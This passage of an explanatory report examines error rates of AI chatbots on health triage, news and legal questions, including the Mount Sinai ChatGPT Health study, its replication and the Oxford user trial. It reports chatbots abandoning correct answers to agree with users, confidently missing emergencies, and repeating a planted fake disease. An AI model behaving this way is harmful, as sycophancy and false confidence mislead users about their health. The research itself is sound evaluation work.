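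The models recommended less urgent care than the person needed in 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings available, 95.6 percent were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. The models chose the wrong level of urgency 786 times in all, usually one that was too urgent. Only about 70 ratings were not high, so at least 700 of those wrong choices must have had a high rating.

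The explanations also gave users little warning that the advice was wrong. In the missed emergencies, the models often described a severe deterioration correctly, then justified waiting because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. To a worried relative, that would have sounded like a sensible reason to wait until the next day.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models without the additional instructions and safety systems of a consumer chatbot, and specifically asked them to rate their confidence. The test therefore does not measure how sure chatbots sound in ordinary conversation. Some of the 786 errors are debatable, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63 percent of the time. If anything, this makes the models' confidence ratings look worse, because a well-calibrated adviser would be less sure about cases on which clinicians disagree.

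Challenging the answer is a poor test too, because chatbots tend to change their answers to agree with the user. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports that every model in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back.

### What web search adds

Search directly addresses the problem of rare facts. If the chatbot finds the official page for Dana's benefit, it can read "30 days" there instead of depending on its training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations.

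Search does not fully solve the problem. When a search finds nothing useful, a model may still guess because it was trained to do well on right-or-wrong tests. Search also can't show which benefit Dana meant, and the chatbot can misread even the right page, for instance by taking the time limit for a second appeal as the limit for the first.

The web page a chatbot draws on may itself be wrong. An advice site not updated since the rules changed looks much like a current one, and other pages repeat false claims. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave it misinformation, both before and after it had published articles correcting the claims.

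People can also plant false pages. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. In early 2024 her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to screen use. They published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. The papers contained obvious clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up.

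By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these replies answered questions that named the disease, but others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. The short delay suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the papers by searching, since models usually take much longer to absorb new text through training. Inventing the name also made the deception easier, because there were no accurate pages about bixonimania to contradict the false ones.

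Some scientists also cited the fake papers, apparently without reading them, so the failure was not limited to machines. The trick would probably not work now with the name bixonimania, because it has its own Wikipedia page. A newly invented disease would be a fairer test of current models.

### False details in the question

The false information may also come from the user. Suppose Dana had asked, "My 60 days to appeal started on 1 March, so when do they end?" A chatbot could correctly calculate 30 April and still confirm her mistake. Answers in ordinary text usually accept what the question assumes, and a model trained on that text tends to do the same.

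Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine. They wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading models of the time, which are now old. The models routinely accepted the invented term and explained it in detail. When the researchers added one line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, the errors fell by nearly half. The warning didn't identify the false detail, so the models could evidently treat a doubtful term with more caution than they did by default.

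Patients are unlikely to invent a disease, but they may well misspell a drug, misremember a diagnosis or repeat something from a video. They are also unlikely to warn the chatbot that their question may contain a mistake. The company that makes the chatbot could include that warning in the chatbot's standing instructions.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in Russian by Губайловский, reports a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models almost never invent references. Three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user, which probably makes chatbots less likely to correct a false detail in a question. In October 2026 Mount Sinai announced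 a study in which safety prompts helped models make safer clinical choices, so a warning can apparently still improve on the default behaviour of more recent models.

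## How often answers to everyday questions are wrong

A chatbot's measured error rate can change a great deal depending on which questions researchers choose, what form of answer they ask for or what standard they use to mark it. In 2026 two research teams tested chatbots on the same medical cases, and their figures for missed emergencies ranged from 17 to 52 percent.

### Thirty-three missed emergencies

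OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They started with 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as blood results, making 60 cases.

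The researchers then varied four details in every case: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to get. Each detail had two options, so there were 16 versions of each of the 60 cases, which produced 960 answers.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide whether each patient should monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately. In half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The best-known results come from the other half, which had only one correct level.

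When patients needed to go to the emergency department, ChatGPT Health instead recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (51.6 percent). It also recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 answers about problems that needed only monitoring at home, though it never recommended the emergency department for these.

The 64 emergency answers concerned only two conditions. Worsening asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that develops when the body lacks insulin. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, all five occurred when the message included test results, because the chatbot had treated some of the normal values as reassuring.

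*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports as *Peer Review File*. One referee objected that the main claim rested on four emergency cases. In response, the researchers tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 128 times. They reported this result separately and kept 52 percent as the main figure. Their data support several other rates:

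| Answers counted | Too little urgency | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two original emergency conditions | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| Those two and the four added later | 33 of 192 | 17% |
| All original cases with one correct level | 43 of 480 | 9% |
| All original cases | 46 of 960 | 5% |

The 5 percent figure is low partly because many of the cases were minor, and a chatbot can't recommend too little care to someone who should stay at home. The 52 percent figure is for two emergencies that are hard to recognise. Neither figure can be used to estimate how many real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss, because the researchers chose conditions to cover many areas of medicine, not to match the conditions users have. The same referee noted that most of the 16 variations barely affected the answers, so the study contained far fewer than 960 separate tests.

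### The same cases in a different format

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and rate its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these instructions mattered. They gave the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original wording in some runs and the same facts rewritten in a patient's voice in others. A physician checked every rewritten case, and the team replaced eight whose meaning had changed. In some runs the models had to answer with a letter. In others they answered in ordinary prose, and two LLMs placed those answers on the four-level scale.

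| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | All 60 cases marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Prose | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's voice | Prose | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 21% | 84% |

The share of correct answers varied by less than six percentage points, but the highest under-triage rate for emergencies was three times the lowest. When the questions used the patient's wording and the models answered in prose, the judges placed every missed emergency at "within 24 to 48 hours", although the answers had recommended care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check.

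The four-level scale has no level for that advice, which falls between seeing a doctor within two days and going to the emergency department now. The two LLM judges classified it differently. Of the same six prose answers to the originally worded ketoacidosis case, one judge counted one as emergency advice and the other counted five.

Of the 720 prose answers to the patient-style messages, 60 percent made urgent care depend on information the model did not have, such as a temperature or a glucose reading. More than a third asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore call the test format part of the result, because it determines whether a plan to check something first counts as a correct answer or a missed emergency.

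Prose does not always lower scores. In an earlier experiment, the team used its own asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in words. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The team first concluded that natural messages improve triage, but dropped that general claim when the original cases gave the opposite result.

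Each format also produced new answers, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the marking and how much from changes in the advice.

### What the replication leaves unresolved

The 17 percent rate does not correct the 52 percent rate, because the two come from different sets of answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 variations of each case, with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care. On those same four emergency cases, ChatGPT Health had missed one, or 25 percent, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the difference in answers compared. When the team ran all 16 variations of the symptoms-only cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in seven for asthma and nine for ketoacidosis, while GPT-5.2 recommended it every time. A person's chance of good advice can therefore depend on which chatbot they use and on details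 that should not matter.

The six models did badly in every format on an asthma case described only by its symptoms. They recommended the emergency department in four of 12 answers when the case used the original wording and they answered with a letter, and in none when it used the patient's wording and they answered in prose. The three physicians in the original study considered this case an emergency, but the physician who reviewed answers for the replication considered a doctor within 24 to 48 hours appropriate, so experts disagree about whether the models were wrong. But someone at home with a tight chest rarely has blood results, and the models also did worst overall on cases without test results. In prose, they got 73 percent of those cases right, compared with 85 percent of cases with results.

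Conditional advice also relies on the patient to read all of it and check the condition. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who owns a ketone meter and reads to the end of the reply. A patient who remembers only "see a doctor today" on a Saturday evening may wait until Monday.

The replication did not test the product's suicide-prevention banner, which links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and never when the message also contained normal test results. Whether the chatbot answers with a letter or in prose does not explain why a normal blood test would stop the banner from appearing.

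### How OpenAI and the researchers responded

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the Mount Sinai study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gave a misleading picture of its performance. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), the company also objected, more specifically, that follow-up questions by the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. The replication partly supports that objection, since the models often asked questions when the format allowed it.

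Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered a similar criticism during peer review. They defended the single letter because it made the results reproducible, and they added to the paper's limitations that it might hide more nuanced advice. They also argued that the tidy cases probably made ChatGPT Health look better than it would in practice, because real people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replied that patients also describe symptoms wrongly, but a chatbot can ask them for more information. Only testing can show which effect is larger, and they call for studies in which a scripted patient answers the chatbot's questions before its advice is graded.

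According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the original team planned to keep testing updated versions. The researchers advised people to seek care directly for worsening symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath, but did not advise them to give up health chatbots.

### Other tests of medical advice

Several other teams found rates of missed emergencies below 52 percent. In a psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 models missed 5.5 percent of emergencies, but this rate depended on the marking standard. It rose to 8.1 percent for the same answers when the researchers counted only cases that at least three quarters of clinicians had rated as emergencies.

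*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 high-risk answers. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11.

Specialised health assistants also miss urgent cases. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* evaluated one on 772 simulated patients, with at least three physicians rating each case. The assistant recommended less urgent care than needed in 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9 percent). The researchers had required in advance that the true rate be clearly below 5 percent, so the assistant failed that test. It also failed their standard for less urgent cases, but met the one for not recommending too much care.

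### News and current affairs

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the broadest test of chatbots' answers about the news. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and judged that 45 percent had at least one significant problem.

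That figure covers more than false statements. The journalists found serious problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31 percent of answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 percent. These shares add up to 51 percent, which is more than the 45 percent total, so at least 6 percent of answers had both problems. The 20 percent figure is the better measure of how often the news itself was badly wrong. The sourcing figure matters more to someone checking an answer, since a wrong attribution sends them to the wrong place.

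The average also combines very different rates for different products. According to the EBU, Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three must have averaged about 35 percent.

The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because the assistants use their reporting and compete for their audiences. This doesn't make the journalists' judgments wrong, but others might have been more lenient about attribution. The EBU cited the study when it called for enforceable rules on AI companies in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. By then the figures were at least nine months old, and the share of people who use chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 percent in a year.

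More recent audits have looked at errors that a count of false statements would miss. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which lent subtle legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### Search summaries, money and legal rights

The error rates for health and news don't apply to Dana's question about her appeal. Rules on benefits, tax and refunds differ between countries and change on fixed dates, and people asking about them often leave out the fact that decides the answer. The EBU's figures don't apply to AI search summaries either, because the journalists tested chatbots, and someone who gets a summary may have typed only two or three words.

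The marking problem from the medical tests would also affect legal questions. Suppose 100 people in Dana's position ask a chatbot how long they have to appeal. It correctly answers 30 days in 45 cases and wrongly answers 60 days in 20. In the other 35, it says the limit depends on the benefit and tells them to check the letter. The error rate is 20 percent if only the wrong figure counts as an error, 31 percent if the tester also leaves out the answers that gave no figure, and 55 percent if every answer other than 30 days counts as an error. For Dana, being told to check the letter would have been as useful as the right date, since the deadline was on its second page.

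Tests of chatbot answers about money and tax should also count errors in each direction separately, because a deadline given too late, like Dana's, does more harm than one given too early.

### What OpenAI reports about its newer models

OpenAI's documentation gives relative improvements more readily than error rates. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71 percent in two months. The figure comes from automated monitoring of real conversations, which avoids the artificiality of a test. But OpenAI did not give the starting rate. If it was 10 percent, the new rate is 2.9 percent, and if it was 1 percent, the new rate is 0.29 percent. The monitoring also counts only the problems it detects, and it may well miss a confident error about an obscure drug.

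OpenAI also compared its free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with physicians who wrote answers to typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's answers higher and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. The comparison is useful because many people's alternative to a chatbot is advice from a person, who can also be wrong. It is limited because OpenAI designed the test and a doctor who writes a reply can't examine the patient.

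OpenAI acknowledged in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and encouraged users to verify important information. It also reported that, among people with access to the original ChatGPT Health, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside it. The Mount Sinai researchers therefore tested a feature that even people with access to it mostly bypassed, and errors in ordinary ChatGPT conversations probably matter more.

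### How to read an error rate

The severity of the errors matters as much as their number. Of the 786 wrong choices in the psychiatric test, 763 were too urgent, and most of those would have led to an unnecessary appointment. A small rate of serious errors can do more harm. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If, for illustration, one in 10,000 of them had an emergency, a 5.5 percent miss rate would mean about 1,650 people a week being told to wait, and a 52 percent miss rate would mean 15,600.

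Paying users often get a different model from free users. In July 2026 OpenAI gave free users GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its strongest model for health. A test of the best model is therefore a poor guide to what most people see. The test format can also hide the difference between models. In the replication, GPT-5.3 Instant, which was available to free users, did about as well as the stronger GPT-5.4 on the patient-style messages when both answered with a letter. When they answered in prose, as chatbots normally do, GPT-5.3 Instant got 74 percent right and GPT-5.4 got 82 percent.

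A single-message test can make a chatbot look worse than it is, because researchers grade its first reply as a final answer even if that reply is a question. It can also make the chatbot look better than it is, because the researchers have already put every relevant fact in the message. The messages in the psychiatric test were about 560 words long, while Dana's question was a single sentence.

The date of a test matters because companies replace models within months. According to their log, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health when it ran on GPT-5-mini. OpenAI had replaced that model by the time it opened the health features to all US users in July. Newer models are not always better at everything. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions from four model families, and overall accuracy rose in two and fell in two. The accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro rose by 25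 percentage points, but the newer version recognised one fewer of the 28 emergencies.

General rankings are also a poor guide to how well a chatbot does a particular task. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues asked three chatbots to find the medical studies relevant to a health question, and compared the results with the studies experts had selected for reviews of the same subject (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). On average, ChatGPT found 63 percent of the experts' selections, Claude 37 percent and Gemini 17 percent. Without search or other tools, all three had scored between 41 and 45 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic knowledge, and Gemini had scored the highest.

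## What is lost between the person and the chatbot

In most tests of medical chatbots, researchers type in the question and mark the reply. A person at home, without training, has to choose which facts to mention and then work out what the answer means for them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people manage this. Three chatbots working alone named a relevant illness in 94.9 percent of cases, but people who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5 percent.

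### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems a person might face at home, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant facts, so participants had to work out which ones mattered. The doctors revised each text until they all agreed on which of five kinds of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

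The 1,298 participants were UK adults who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, each similar in makeup to the UK population. Three groups used a chatbot without knowing which one. One group had OpenAI's GPT-4o, another had Meta's Llama 3, and the third had Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

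Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose one of the five kinds of care and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Most completed two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. A list counted as right if any condition on it matched the answer key, though participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

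The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care. Across the groups, about 43 percent of answers were right, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and people in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

In a summary on an Oxford website, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment than a chatbot. The trial supports this for naming the illness. It gives no reason to prefer either approach for choosing care, which matters more to a patient who may need treatment soon.

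### Following the loss step by step

The table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition came up at each stage. Bean and colleagues give a single upper limit for the final answers of all three chatbot groups.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
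| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

For GPT-4o, the loss was 29 percentage points between the first stage and the second, and at least 31 more between the second and the third. About 31 percent of the correct suggestions that GPT-4o could make alone did not come up in the conversation, and at least 47 percent of those that did come up failed to reach the final answer.

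Participants are not solely responsible for either loss. When testing the chatbots alone, the researchers asked directly for the relevant conditions, but a participant who asked only what to do might have received sound advice that named no illness. Some of the first loss may therefore come from the question rather than from missing facts. The second loss is probably larger than it looks, because some participants must have named a correct condition from their own knowledge when the chatbot did not mention it.

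Command R+ did worst of the three chatbots when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences are small compared with the margins of error, but there is no sign that a chatbot with more medical knowledge passed more of it on to users.

The pattern was different for choosing the right care because the chatbots were much weaker at it. On their own, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7 percent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 percent and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent. Fewer than 44.2 percent of the people using them chose correctly. Even a participant who described everything and followed GPT-4o's advice exactly would have gone to the wrong place about a third of the time.

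### What people leave out

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the chatbot asked, and the other nine did not.

One participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The participant had not mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, presumably because nothing in the written scenario marked those details as important. They would have pointed to gallstones. Dana made the same mistake when she asked about her appeal without naming the benefit.

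Several participants asked mostly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A chatbot can answer that question correctly without mentioning the illness the person has.

*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes two conversations about symptoms of a bleed on the brain in which GPT-4o gave very different advice. One participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers. Another participant wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck and an inability to stand the light, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

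"Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean told the newspaper. Here the small word matters to doctors too, because a sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic sign of a bleed. But a doctor who heard the first description would have asked how the headache began, and GPT-4o did not. It also already had enough information to treat the symptoms as serious, since in the other conversation it linked the stiff neck and sensitivity to light with meningitis.

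More information did not always help. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

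The Star reports that about half the mistakes appeared to be user error, which is a harsh term for not knowing which symptoms mattered. Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know this.

### What people miss in the reply

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 percent of these were right. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7 percent were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad.

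A few participants found ways to judge the suggestions. One held back some symptoms and later used them to test what the chatbot had proposed. Another, whose scenario described kidney stone pain, steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms. Others relied on how the chatbot sounded, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A reply can also be correct in every part and still leave the reader unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice about when to seek care, describes replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions in one long answer. Someone with a stomach ache may read such a reply as advice to rest, go to hospital or write back. The researchers suggest that when a description of symptoms is vague, the chatbot may do better to ask for the missing facts and add a brief safety warning.

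Better answers may also be harder for laypeople to understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three, with ChatGPT rated the most accurate and complete, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A sample of ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 is too limited to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with the loss between the chatbots' replies and the users' answers in the Oxford study.

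Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, though they had done worse at naming the illness and no better at choosing care.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Companies often cite licensing exam scores as evidence of their chatbots' medical ability. Bean and colleagues tested the chatbots on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used collection of licensing exam questions. The chatbots mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60 percent. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right. Across the scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did.

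Medical exam questions leave out both steps at which the Oxford participants lost information. The examiner has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into medical language, and nobody has to read the answer and act on it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing first step the "preformulation gap". In a clinic, a doctor does this step by interviewing the patient and turning their account into a medical case. Performing well on finished cases doesn't show that a chatbot can do it too.

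Simulated patients did better than the human participants at both naming a relevant condition and choosing the right care, even though holding a conversation should bring them closer to human results. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, with instructions to use everyday language and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right care 57.3 percent of the time.

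Simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real users would do well on. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 30 points higher for care on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 10 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care. Copies of one model behave much alike, but people leave out different symptoms and misread different sentences. The scripted patients that Fraile Navarro and colleagues want for triage tests would let a chatbot ask its questions, but they would probably still make it look more useful than it is.

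### Objections to the trial

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had since withdrawn the model in the study and that its current models were far better at health questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests but doubt that this would help real users. Their doubt is reasonable as far as medical knowledge goes, because GPT-4o could already name a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time and had little room to improve.

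OpenAI also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which directly addresses the first loss. The Star does not give the starting rate. If the old models asked a question in 5 percent of replies, the new ones would ask in about 30 percent, but if the old rate was 1 percent, the new rate would be only about 6 percent.

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, objected that people might talk differently about their own health than about an invented case. Real patients could do better or worse than the participants. A person in pain can answer a question about where it hurts, which a written scenario might leave out, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. But the participants had their symptoms clearly written down, whereas real patients have to notice and remember theirs, sometimes while frightened.

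Participants received £2.25, so some may have hurried. The control group received the same amount but did better at naming conditions, so low pay alone can't explain the gap between the groups. It might explain some of the gap between the chatbots alone and the people using them.

The scenarios covered common conditions, which may have favoured the control group because a person may recognise them or quickly find them on a health website. Bean and colleagues say the results might differ for rarer conditions. The control group also searched before AI search summaries were widespread, so a repeat of the trial today would partly compare one LLM with another.

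### Chatbots that ask first

The largest later study tested whether a chatbot can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described their own symptoms to an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the researchers work at Google. They randomly assigned each user one of five versions of the assistant. One let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

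The researchers counted the assistant as right if its first five possible diagnoses included the one the user reported receiving from a health professional. The versions that asked standard questions were right in 77.5 percent of cases and those that chose their own in 72.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions were 27.57 percent more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The user-led version was therefore right in about 59 percent of cases if that figure is a relative increase, or about 47 percent if it means percentage points.

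This is good evidence from people with real symptoms that asking helps. But the accuracy figures cover only the 1,228 users who reported a usable diagnosis, and the researchers had removed conversations with too little information for any medical assessment. Those conversations are the worst examples of the first loss, so ordinary users would probably get less accurate lists.

Physicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the assistant. They could not ask their own questions, so this does not show that the assistant would outperform a doctor in a consultation.

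Breda and colleagues measured what the assistant listed, which corresponds to the middle row of the Oxford table, but not whether users understood the list or chose the right care. An interview could eliminate the loss that occurs before the assistant gives its list without reducing the loss that occurs afterward.

People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In a small study reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eight of ten participants preferred a prototype that answered after asking questions for four turns over one that answered immediately. Many also wanted advice on managing a condition, which the early prototypes were slow to provide.

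But answering questions may make people less careful with the reply. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that participants spent an average of 55 seconds reading an LLM's response when it had first asked them clarifying questions, compared with 81 seconds when it responded straight away. They opened its sources 37 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent. The questions may have made the response easier to assess, but they may also have given people the impression that the LLM had already taken care of the details. In that case, a chatbot that asks more questions could reduce the first loss and increase the second.

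### Whether the gap has narrowed

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with a 2026 model. Several recent studies of patients and chatbots measure other things. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports on 98 patients at a Boston clinic who talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors followed the conversations live and received the transcripts, so they could catch what the patient left out or misunderstood. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist visits, mainly measured consultation length, coordination of care and ease of communication.

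Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study of patients' decisions in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. That is encouraging, but the platform was built for assessing symptoms, and the result may not apply to a general chatbot, where the user decides what to mention. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, research on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice about symptoms also relies largely on what they say they intend to do, rather than on what they actually do.

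Two registered trials come closer to the Oxford design. Veeva lists one, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. It compares people who use an LLM with people who use an ordinary search engine, and with their own first guesses. The researchers have completed the trial but do not seem to have published the results.

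The other began in July 2026 at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan and should finish in July 2027. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, its 220 participants will work through medical scenarios with either the standard GPT-4o or a new version. The new version must ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything, then list the possible conditions, how likely each is and what care to seek, with brief reasons.

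Both groups use GPT-4o, so any improvement will come from how the chatbot conducts the conversation, not from greater medical knowledge. But the new version changes both the questions and the layout of the answer, so a better result would not show which of the two losses had shrunk.

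## How readily people accept wrong answers

In ordinary use, nobody knows which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, so researchers have it give wrong answers on purpose and count how many people follow them. The share has ranged from about a fifth to nearly all, depending largely on how sure people were of their own answer and whether anyone told them when the chatbot was wrong.

### A chatbot rigged to be right or wrong

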